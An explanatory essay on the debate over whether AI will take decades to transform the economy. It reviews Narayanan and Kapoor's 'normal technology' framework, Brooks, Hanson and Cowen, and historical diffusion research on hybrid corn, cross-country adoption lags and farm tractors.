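# Why AI may take decades to change the economy, and the engineering it would require

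## The claim that AI will take decades to change the economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2012, and much of the public first noticed in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Experts disagree about how soon AI will change the economy as a whole, including what people do at work, how firms organise themselves and how much a country produces. Many economists and computer scientists expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Others, including many who build AI systems, expect it within years. Much of the disagreement is about what has to happen after someone has trained a good model, rather than about AI itself.

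Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries come to use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy consider it a general-purpose technology too, and draw much of their evidence from earlier ones.

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. He and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to arrive "on the timescale of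 decades" rather than suddenly, and they present this as a median outcome, without probabilities.

The models have improved a great deal since the essay appeared. By December 2026 the strongest ones work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own with software tools, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also contribute to research. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), reported that three computer scientists had found a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network with the least total weight. The field had sought such an algorithm for decades, and the three credited an AI model with the main ideas. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and more than a billion people use it. It has become better at ordinary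 paid work too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, still less than half of the projects.

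### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from the theory of the diffusion of innovations, which studies how new practices spread through a population. The older scheme has three stages, which are invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two stages, so their framework has four.

The process starts with methods, meaning new ways of building and training AI and the capabilities that result. These methods produce a base model, which is the trained model before anyone builds a product around it. Hardly anyone uses a base model directly, just as nobody uses electricity directly. People use electricity through lamps and washing machines, which somebody had to invent. The next stage is therefore the application, a product or system that uses a model to do a particular job for a user. Early adoption follows, as individuals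 and firms start using the application and find out what it is good for. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations, skills, laws and habits change in ways that let the technology have its full effect.

Narayanan used software engineering to illustrate the stages in his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, which were also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. For each stage, he gave a way to measure it and a limit on its speed.

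| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with the product | The last mile of product development; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
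| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

By the July 2026 keynote, the two middle rows had changed. The product was now the coding agent. Professionals had tried "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in words and lets the model write it, found it a poor way to make production software, and turned to more disciplined methods. The bottom row, adaptation, had not changed. Narayanan told the conference that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun even in software, one of the quickest fields to take up AI. He speculated that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without the usual bugs and security holes, there would be little sense in one program serving billions of people. Each team could have its own, and the work of making software might move from software companies to the firms that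 use it.

That pattern fits the framework well, but it also fits the first year or two of a fast transformation, so it does not favour either side yet.

People on the two sides often talk past each other about how fast AI is spreading, so it helps to distinguish three terms. Deployment means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use it. Diffusion is the spread of use, and of deeper use, through a whole economy. Software companies can now deploy to hundreds of millions of people in a day, which is easy to mistake for diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

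But the use of thinking models rose sharply with OpenAI's next release, GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. This change to the product removed, almost at once, a barrier that users' habits had kept up for most of a year. Some of what looks like slow human behaviour is therefore caused by poor menu design.

Institutions are harder to fix in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that users learn at a slow but fairly predictable rate, whereas reforms that need many parties to act together may not happen at all. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not replacing it.

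### Slow models, slow products, slow institutions

Someone who says that AI will take decades to change the economy may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may mean that the models will improve slowly, or that good models will take a long time to become dependable products. Ege Erdil, a forecaster with multi-decade timelines, relies partly on the first argument. The second is the worry behind the "decade of agents" that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spoken of. Narayanan and Kapoor explained the delay by comparing two systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they have to practise on real roads, so their developers could only expand the trials gradually, and the process took more than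 two decades. Firms present a milder version of the same problem, because much of what they know isn't written down and an application may have to learn it separately at each firm.

Finally, people and institutions may change slowly even when the products are good. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, so that an official or a company can make decisions about them. Most use simple regression, a statistical technique many decades old, and none use modern AI methods. They attribute this largely to safety, since complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee. That may well be right, but these are some of the most sensitive decisions a public body makes, so they are poor evidence of how quickly marketing or bookkeeping will adopt AI. Newer methods also may not predict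 people's lives much better, in which case the continued use of regression is not a sign of slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly mainly because institutions change slowly, and secondarily because products take time to develop. They wrote in their essay that this argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit. They kept to this position even when it lost them allies. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these new sympathisers had probably misunderstood it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough the next day should not count as evidence against their view.

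They also hold some views about the limits of models, which are easier to refute. In the essay they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025. A tie does not clearly refute the prediction, but the trend is against it. The argument about institutions does not depend on this prediction.

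An argument that no model release can contradict is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis, that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, a very weak claim and almost a tautology. That is a fair description, but the thesis doesn't imply that the change will take decades. A chain could have four links, each with its own speed limit, and still take only six years. A forecast of decades depends on how tight the limits are, and to estimate that, Narayanan and Kapoor turn to history, chiefly that of electricity, computers and the internet. The forecast is therefore about as good as the comparison with those technologies.

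They also allow for one exception, though its scope is not entirely clear. The keynote presented the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens. Yet they also extend the thesis to self-improving AI in the guide, arguing that many of the limits lie outside the machine. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a better model cannot replace those trials with computation. The two statements are compatible if self-improvement only raises the chance that the thesis is wrong, but they suggest less confidence than the phrase "without limit" would.

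People who expect the change to take years rather than decades dispute the argument about institutions. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts analyzing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, collects their likely replies. Earlier technologies forced firms to redesign jobs around machines, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to existing jobs. AI products might be so useful that people overcome the barriers to adopting them. And it may not matter that most firms are slow if a few faster firms, or a few lightly regulated countries, take their business. *Lab vs. Life* also points out that the essay mixes forecasts with recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should keep people in charge of AI systems and regulate dangerous uses, and some of the slowness they predict comes from societies following that advice. A government that didn't follow it would see faster change,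 at least for a while.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made much of this case in 2017 in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Brooks had directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and founded iRobot and Rethink Robotics. A news story had claimed that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, and would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were then doing grounds and maintenance work. He listed seven errors behind such forecasts, and the seventh was about the speed of deployment.

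Brooks observed that web companies can change their software hourly, because an extra copy costs nothing and they can withdraw a faulty version. People in that business come to think the rest of the world works the same way. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, and technicians still program them as if they were wiring relays together. Changing the flow of control in a typical plant takes weeks of work by consultants, followed by teams of tradespeople. One large maker of the equipment told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. The longer version on his blog adds the example of the American nuclear missile force, whose launch system then relied on eight-inch floppy disks.

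The 2017 article also argued that AI models would improve slowly, and that part has proved less accurate. Brooks called the success of deep learning an isolated event and warned against expecting further gains of the same size at regular intervals. Those gains came, but his remarks about factories do not depend on that mistake.

Brooks has since put numbers on the argument in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He estimates that research takes ten to twenty years or more to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes another twenty or more to reach mass use, and reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years of use at scale, while hype moves faster. He bases these figures on a handful of cases he knows well. *Deployment at scale takes decades* (April 2025) describes one of his own. In 1985, he and a French team independently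 found a way for a robot to correct its map when it returns to a place it has already visited, and the technique took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Such cases show that long delays are common in his field, but not how common, since he picked them to make the point. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and he offered no measurements either way.

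The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from economics. His post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses "GPT" in the economists' sense of general-purpose technology. To get value from steam, electricity or personal computers, firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, meaning the other equipment and arrangements a new technology needs to be productive. Hanson expects the same of AI and thinks one can see this without following the technical details. He recalls that economists who made this argument during the dot-com boom were told they "didn't get it", but turned out to be basically right.

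Hanson's slow forecast also rests on his view that human-level AI is at least a century away, a premise Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on. He gave that estimate in an interview with Bergal (2019) and a colleague. He also thinks that if such AI existed and cost no more to rent than a worker, the economy would change extremely fast. The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans* gives his reasoning. A typical factory produces in a few months as much value as it cost to build, so factories that could make everything factories need would double the economy every few months. Human workers are the one input they cannot make. On this view, the barriers that slow today's AI would not hold back a true substitute for workers, so the forecast of decades depends heavily on AI falling short of one.

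Tyler Cowen, another economist, is by contrast optimistic about the models. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he states that none of his reasons rests on doubts about their abilities. He argues that much of the economy, including government and education, will be slow to use AI well. Where AI does speed up part of a process, the remaining human steps limit the overall gain. Ten times as many good ideas for drugs will not produce ten times as many drugs if the regulator still approves them at the old rate. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says took up to forty years, and guesses that it will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After thirty years, the economy would be about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

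### When the count starts and when it stops

These authors all speak of decades, but they measure different periods. The start could be 2012, when deep learning overtook older methods of labelling images, or 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Brooks traces the research back to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron. If AI needs twenty years to change the economy, the change will be complete in 2032 counting from deep learning, or in 2042 counting from ChatGPT. A forecast of twenty years from 2012 gives the same date as a forecast of six years made in 2026, though the people making them may think they disagree.

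The choice of end point matters even more. AI has arguably already reached wide use. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% within three years of theirs. The comparison fairly starts both counts at a product ordinary people could buy, but it includes any use at all, which favours AI because computers were expensive and many people in the survey used AI only now and then. Hanson sets a much harder test, a visible effect on economic growth or on the share of people in work. Narayanan's test, that firms have fundamentally reorganised work, is harder still in one respect. In July 2026 he put that "a couple of decades" away, or roughly the mid-2040s. Brooks's fifty years of use at scale would end in the 2070s even if counted from 2022.

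Factory electrification is the favourite precedent for the claim that AI will take decades to change the economy. The forty years usually given for it run from Edison's first central power station to clear gains in productivity, and exclude the earlier decades of electrical science. The equivalent starting point for AI would be the first product on general sale, which suggests 2022 rather than 2012.

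### Who expects decades and who expects years

Those who expect decades have mostly spent their careers on the later stages. Brooks has built and sold robots. Narayanan leads a team that tests whether AI agents are fit for real use, and he and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries found their essay close to what they were already seeing. Hanson was an AI researcher from the boom of the 1980s until 1993, and says he believed the hype. Such experience shows people how long things take, but it may also lead them to expect the next technology to behave like the last.

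People who expect the change to take years rather than decades more often work on the models or study them closely. They include many people at the AI companies and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They saw how fast the models were improving while outsiders were still doubtful. They also tend to work in or near software, where AI has spread unusually quickly and users can often fix the tools themselves.

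Both groups have something to gain. AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid change, and Brooks accuses promoters of using such promises to manipulate capital markets. That charge does not fit everyone who predicts rapid change, since *AI 2027* is a warning about the future it describes. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and Brooks also appealed for steady research funding in his April 2025 post. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to the same wish.

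Training in economics doesn't settle the question either. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who knows the history of general-purpose technologies as well as Hanson does. McAfee expects generative AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than that, and that many who have tried have found it hard. Expectations have also changed. *Lab vs. Life* notes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered "within decades" a fast timeline for AI to transform the economy.

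## How long earlier technologies took to spread

The expectation that AI will take decades to change the economy comes largely from experience with earlier technologies. Older research on these technologies tracks the share of people or firms in one place that use a new technology. Newer research compares countries, estimating when a technology arrived in each and how heavily each came to use it. Neither measures how long a technology took to raise productivity, which is what most people want to know about AI.

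### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

The older method goes back to American farming in the 1930s and 1940s. Breeders had learned to cross specially inbred lines of corn to get seed that yielded more than ordinary varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some states took it up so much sooner than farmers in others. The study, an economics thesis that also became an article in *Econometrica*, covered 31 states and 132 smaller farming districts. In each, the percentage of corn land under hybrid seed rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Griliches summarised each of these S-shaped paths with a logistic curve:

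$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here P is the percentage at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the growth parameter, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is proportional to both the level reached and the distance left to the ceiling, so the curve is steepest halfway up.

The time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on b. The ratio of land already converted to land still to convert, P/(K − P), equals e raised to the power a + bt. This ratio is 1/9 at the 10% mark and 9 at the 90% mark, so it must grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the rise takes about 4.4/b years. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of corn land in 1935 to 90% in 1940. If the ceiling was 100%, b was about 0.99, and the rise from 10% to 90% took about 4.4 years. In a state where b was half as large, it would have taken almost nine years.

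The speed at which hybrid corn spread depended mainly on how much farmers gained financially by switching. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so they added many more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land. Farmers with good land and a lot of corn switched fastest. The share of corn acreage eventually planted with hybrids varied for the same reason. By 1959 it was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed wasn't profitable on the worst fields.

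The South adopted hybrid corn late because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality, which is why Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. Good hybrids for southern conditions were only starting to appear in 1944, so low adoption there at the time didn't show that southern farmers were cautious. AI applications may also need separate development for each industry or firm. If so, low use in an industry could mean that nobody has yet built a product that works there, and survey figures alone wouldn't distinguish this from reluctance.

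Logistic curves describe completed adoption much better than they forecast adoption still under way. While P is small, the formula is close to K × e^a × e^(bt), in which the ceiling K and e^a appear only as a product. Early data therefore cannot distinguish a technology that will reach 20% of users from one that will reach 100%. Griliches, with the advantage of hindsight, estimated the ceilings by trying different values until the plotted data fell on a straight line. He warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn could still raise a ceiling.

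### Why the S-curve fails once intensity counts

Most studies in this tradition count adopters but don't measure how much each one uses the technology, which economists call intensity of use. Intensity varies a great deal among adopters. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. In *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, Comin and Mestieri (2013) point out that a company usually counts as an adopter whether one of its workers uses a technology or all of them do. For example, the number of payment card transactions per person is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, but a survey of card ownership measures only the share.

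How intensively people use a technology can matter more than whether they adopt it. Around 1910, cotton mills in many countries had the same spindles and looms, and most of the productivity gap between countries came from how intensively the mills used them.

Technologies often stop following an S-curve when adoption is measured by how much people use them. The share of homes with electricity cannot pass 100%, but the amount each person uses can keep growing as people find new uses for it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found this pattern in data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, published in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. In a 2013 survey, Comin and Mestieri reported that a logistic (S-shaped) curve fit the data poorly in 53% of the 3,921 technology-country pairs where it could reasonably apply. In about half of those poor fits, the ceiling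 kept rising, as it did for cars, personal computers and cash machines.

AI is likely to follow the same pattern. The share of workers who have tried it must level off eventually, and we could infer little from that about how much of their work it does.

### Separating arrival from intensity

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used totals that governments had recorded for other reasons, such as steamship tonnage or the number of telephones, to estimate when a technology arrived in a country. They did not need a survey of adopters, and their data cover 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

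If one plots the logarithm of such a total against time, the curves for different countries look like copies of one bent line, shifted to the right and downwards. The shift to the right is the adoption lag, the estimated number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The downward shift reflects lower intensity of use. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the equation is:

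$$\log(\text{use}) = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

The invention year is τ and the adoption lag is D, so the last bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. Only β₁ and D differ between countries. The last term makes the curve bend. Its slope is β₃ divided by the years since arrival, so it is ten times steeper after five years than after fifty. A country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn justify this shape with a model in which a technology arrives as a stream of new versions, where the first few add a lot to what a country can do with it and later ones add less.

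For merchant steamships and motorships, Comin and Hobijn count from the first American steamboat patent in 1788 and estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Each date is the year in which a country on the common curve would have had to start to end up with the fleet it had, not the recorded year of its first steamship. The common curve fits poorly in some cases. For Japan it explains only 14% of the variation, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of the merchant fleet.

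The average lag was 47 years in this version of the study and 45 in the version published in 2010. Comin and Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric vehicles in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Their average was 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. These studies share a method and most of their data, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

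The average hides enormous variation, as a selection from the WIPO paper shows.

| Technology | Invention year used | Average lag (years) | Countries | What the data count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for cotton | 1779 | 117 | 25 | Spindles |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 | Electricity produced |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 | Cars in use |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 | Electricity produced |
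| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 21 | Vehicles in use |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 | Computers |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 | Users |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 | People within range of a network |

### What the lags measure

Lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later arrived, on average, 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before computers. In the WIPO paper, lags fall by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so they halve roughly every 62 years. Extending that trend gives a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, but ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026).

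An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, and by this measure generative AI has already finished spreading. But people who expect AI to take decades to change the economy are talking about what happens after it arrives, so the lag is a poor measure of how long that change will take.

Electricity took an average of 49 years to arrive in a country, though many of the countries were poor and a tenth had it within 19 years. This average is easy to confuse with the forty years of factory electrification because the numbers are close, but the forty-year period ends with productivity gains. Arrival and reorganisation are different processes, so faster arrival does not necessarily mean faster reorganisation.

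A country may also have a technology without using it heavily. Comin and Mestieri describe a separate measure, the usage lag, which is the number of years since the United States had the level of use that another country has now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years, although electricity had long since arrived in Uruguay.

The most striking figures in the table are among the least reliable. The 4G series counts people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so its two-year lag shows how quickly companies put up equipment. For 2G, 3G, 4G and electric vehicles, the average estimated date of arrival falls within about a year of the first year for which Fink and colleagues had data, so the estimates may partly reflect when record-keeping began. The abstract of their paper gives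 a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the only two in the sample are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years.

Fink and colleagues discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that had a country adopting a technology more than ten years before its invention. This left 57% of the country-technology pairs, and only 23 of 110 countries for 2G. Even among the remaining estimates, the lowest for the internet put its arrival nine years before its invention. An error of that size is larger than the average lag for the internet, though it hardly matters for spindles.

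The measured lag also depends on which year is taken as the invention date. Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibre to 1931 and find a lag of 29 years, while the WIPO paper dates it to 1924 and finds 37. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of year. Similarly, Iowa took 22 years to reach 90% adoption of hybrid corn counting from 1918, the date of the cross that made commercial seed practical, but only about five counting from when good seed was on sale in quantity.

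For electric vehicles, the choice of starting date may account for nearly the whole lag. The WIPO paper counts from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, but electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag. The lag is also almost identical across the 21 countries, with a standard deviation of one year. Countries would probably differ more if slow buyers or governments had caused the delay. It looks more like the time manufacturers needed to make a car worth buying, which then reached all of these countries at about the same time. An "adoption lag" can therefore consist mostly of product development, which comes before adoption.

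The selection of technologies also limits what the averages can predict. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and Comin and Mestieri say they assume their 25 are representative of all inventions of the period. Technologies that never caught on are missing, so the average is too optimistic for a new invention picked at random. That bias is less relevant to AI, which is already in wide use, than the list's emphasis on ships, railways, steel furnaces, vehicles and other heavy equipment. The list includes computers and networks but no software product, so it probably overstates how long software takes to arrive.

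### Has intensity of use sped up as well?

To forecast AI's effect on a rich country, it is more useful to ask whether newer technologies reach heavy use sooner than older ones did. Cross-country research appears to answer this, since the WIPO paper finds that the year a technology was invented makes no difference to how intensively advanced economies use it. Fink and colleagues interpret this to mean that rich countries make full use of technologies of any age because they have good infrastructure and institutions.

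The result is an artefact of the method, which defines intensity relative to the average for advanced economies. That average is therefore zero for every technology, old or new, so the method could not have shown a trend. Comin and Mestieri, whose method the WIPO paper follows, say in a footnote that their own flat line for Western countries follows from how the measure is constructed. Lags have shortened dramatically, but nobody has shown with these data whether rich countries now move from first use to heavy use faster, slower or at the same speed.

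Developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, 53% in the WIPO paper and 47% in the 2017 study. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries got later inventions sooner, with a shorter delay behind rich countries, but that the gap in intensity of use widened. The WIPO paper reports that this gap has begun to close for inventions after 1990, but the only such inventions it covers are 2G, 3G and 4G. It puts the intensity of 4G in developing economies at 135% of the level in advanced ones, after adjusting for income. That figure is based on the number of people within range of a signal, so it cannot show that people in developing economies use 4G more.

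Countries have long been adopting new technologies sooner without using them equally deeply, so fast adoption of AI would not by itself show that it is deeply used. This history is a limited guide, because the reasons a poor country uses fewer cars or computers, such as bad roads or scarce credit, may have little to do with why an American insurer uses AI sparingly.

### Choosing a technology to compare with AI

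How long a technology takes to spread depends more on the technology than on the country. In the WIPO paper, differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for 28%. Comparing AI with the internet will therefore produce a very different forecast from comparing it with electricity, even before considering any evidence about AI itself.

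In a summary of its 2026 report, WIPO concluded that cheap, modular technologies that need little new infrastructure spread fastest, while expensive ones that depend on a larger system spread slowly. Chatbots ran on phones, computers and networks that people already had, but electric cars needed charging stations. Clean energy technologies spread more slowly than either, and usually took decades to reach 1% of their market. Nuclear power took 20 years to reach that share in France, and direct reduced iron, a cleaner way of making iron for steel, took 60.

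Regulation can slow a technology even when it needs hardly any equipment. Farmers plant genetically modified seed like any other seed, but WIPO puts the average time from discovery to regulatory approval at 16.5 years. Once the seed was approved, farmers adopted it quickly. Modified cotton covered 80% of American cotton land in about ten years, and it reached the same share in South Africa in five, partly because the country had streamlined its approvals.

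AI fits the fast group well in how quickly it arrived and was first used. How fast it spreads after that depends on the job. Drafting a letter needs a laptop the office already owns, unloading a lorry needs a robot, and a product that diagnoses patients may need a regulator's approval. AI could spread like the internet in some jobs and like electric cars in others, so a single historical comparison would be wrong about much of the economy.

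Hybrid corn needed no new factories or networks, but breeders had to adapt it to each place. It spread within a few years wherever the local version was clearly profitable. If business applications of AI are like this, how long they take to spread will depend on how fast developers can produce versions adapted to each business.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Esposito and Zhang attempt a more direct comparison. For each technology, they date the breakthrough, the first usable product and the mass standard, meaning the version that became the norm.

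| | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard | Years from breakthrough to product | Years from product to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | Not dated | 14 | Not dated |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 | 6 | 4 |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition model, 2012 | GPT-2, a language model, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 6 | 3.7 |

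Esposito and Zhang conclude that the wait from breakthrough to product has shortened since electricity, and that the wait from product to standard has stayed at about four years. The second conclusion rests on two cases. The first conclusion depends on calling Edison's power station a breakthrough, although it was already selling electricity in 1882. If the station counts as a product, electricity's wait falls from fourteen years to three at most. The dates for computing are just as debatable, since businesses were buying mainframe computers long before 1971. Counting GPT-2 as the first AI product is also generous, because few people outside research ever used it.

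Their comparison of use at work counts from the same dates, and AI is ahead. Seven years after the first mass-market PCs, 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work, and seven years after GPT-2, 45% used generative AI for their jobs. Counting from GPT-2 rather than ChatGPT makes AI look slower here, so its lead over the PC is fairly secure, at least for any use at all. However, AI's pace has a precedent, since the internet had reached 42% about six years after it opened to commerce.

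The dates end when each technology reached a mass standard, which was 1981 for computing and 2022 for AI. But American firms were still reorganising around the computer well into the 1990s.

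## How improvement in the base model sets the pace

Reorganisation explains only part of the delay before earlier technologies changed the economy. Early versions were often not good enough, or cheap enough, for most of the people who later bought the technology. People switch early if the old method works badly for them. Others switch only when the new technology improves, its price falls or the old method becomes more expensive. A technology can therefore spread slowly even if everyone adopts it as soon as the benefit to them exceeds the cost.

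If AI spreads this way, faster progress in base models will shorten the wait, but better models will help much less if people take years to use what already works. As with hybrid corn in the American South, economists cannot tell from adoption figures alone which of these caused a delay, so they also look at quality and prices. They have done this most thoroughly for the farm tractor.

### Tractors on American farms

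American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors much faster after 1940, even though a mid-size tractor cost about the same, after inflation, in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. Many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors in the 1920s, and blamed small farms, scarce credit or uncertain incomes.

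Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether ordinary cost-cutting could explain the delay. They simulated the years from 1910 to 1960 with farmers who had no habits to overcome, nothing to learn and no trouble borrowing. The farmers could rent tractors, horses and land by the year, and always chose the most profitable mix. The simulation used actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated tractor quality from the prices and features of almost every model made between 1919 and 1955. Quality more than doubled over that period, so a farmer in the 1950s got a much better machine for a similar price.

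Wages mattered because horses needed more labour than tractors did. Real farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled in the 1940s. The simulated farmers divided their work between tractors and horses according to a rule that follows from the equations:

$$\frac{z_k}{z_h} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_h}{c_k}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Here z_k and z_h are the amounts of work done by tractors and by horses, including their drivers, c_k and c_h are the costs of a unit of each, and α is a fixed weight. The exponent σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated it at about 5.5, which means farmers are very sensitive to cost when choosing between the two. If horse work becomes 10% more expensive relative to tractor work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 68%.

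The simulated number of tractors followed the real one closely, including its S-shape. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the simulation had about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, the simulation had far too few in every decade.

Some of this fit is built in. Manuelli and Seshadri chose parameters that reproduced the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so the test is how well the model matches the timing in between. They also averaged prices and wages over five years, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this partly stands in for the cost of adjusting. After 1940, farmers kept their horses longer than the model predicted, so they may have been somewhat reluctant to switch. Even so, the study shows that a technology can take fifty years to spread with little or no resistance from its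 users.

An average measure of quality also doesn't show which farms a tractor was good for. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, points out that early tractors, such as Ford's Fordson of 1917, could not replace horses on a corn farm "at any price" because they could not drive through growing corn without destroying it. In 1925, International Harvester started selling the Farmall, which stood higher and had adjustable treads. General-purpose designs like it made up more than 85% of tractor production between 1933 and 1940. Between 1925 and 1930, tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s this pattern reversed.

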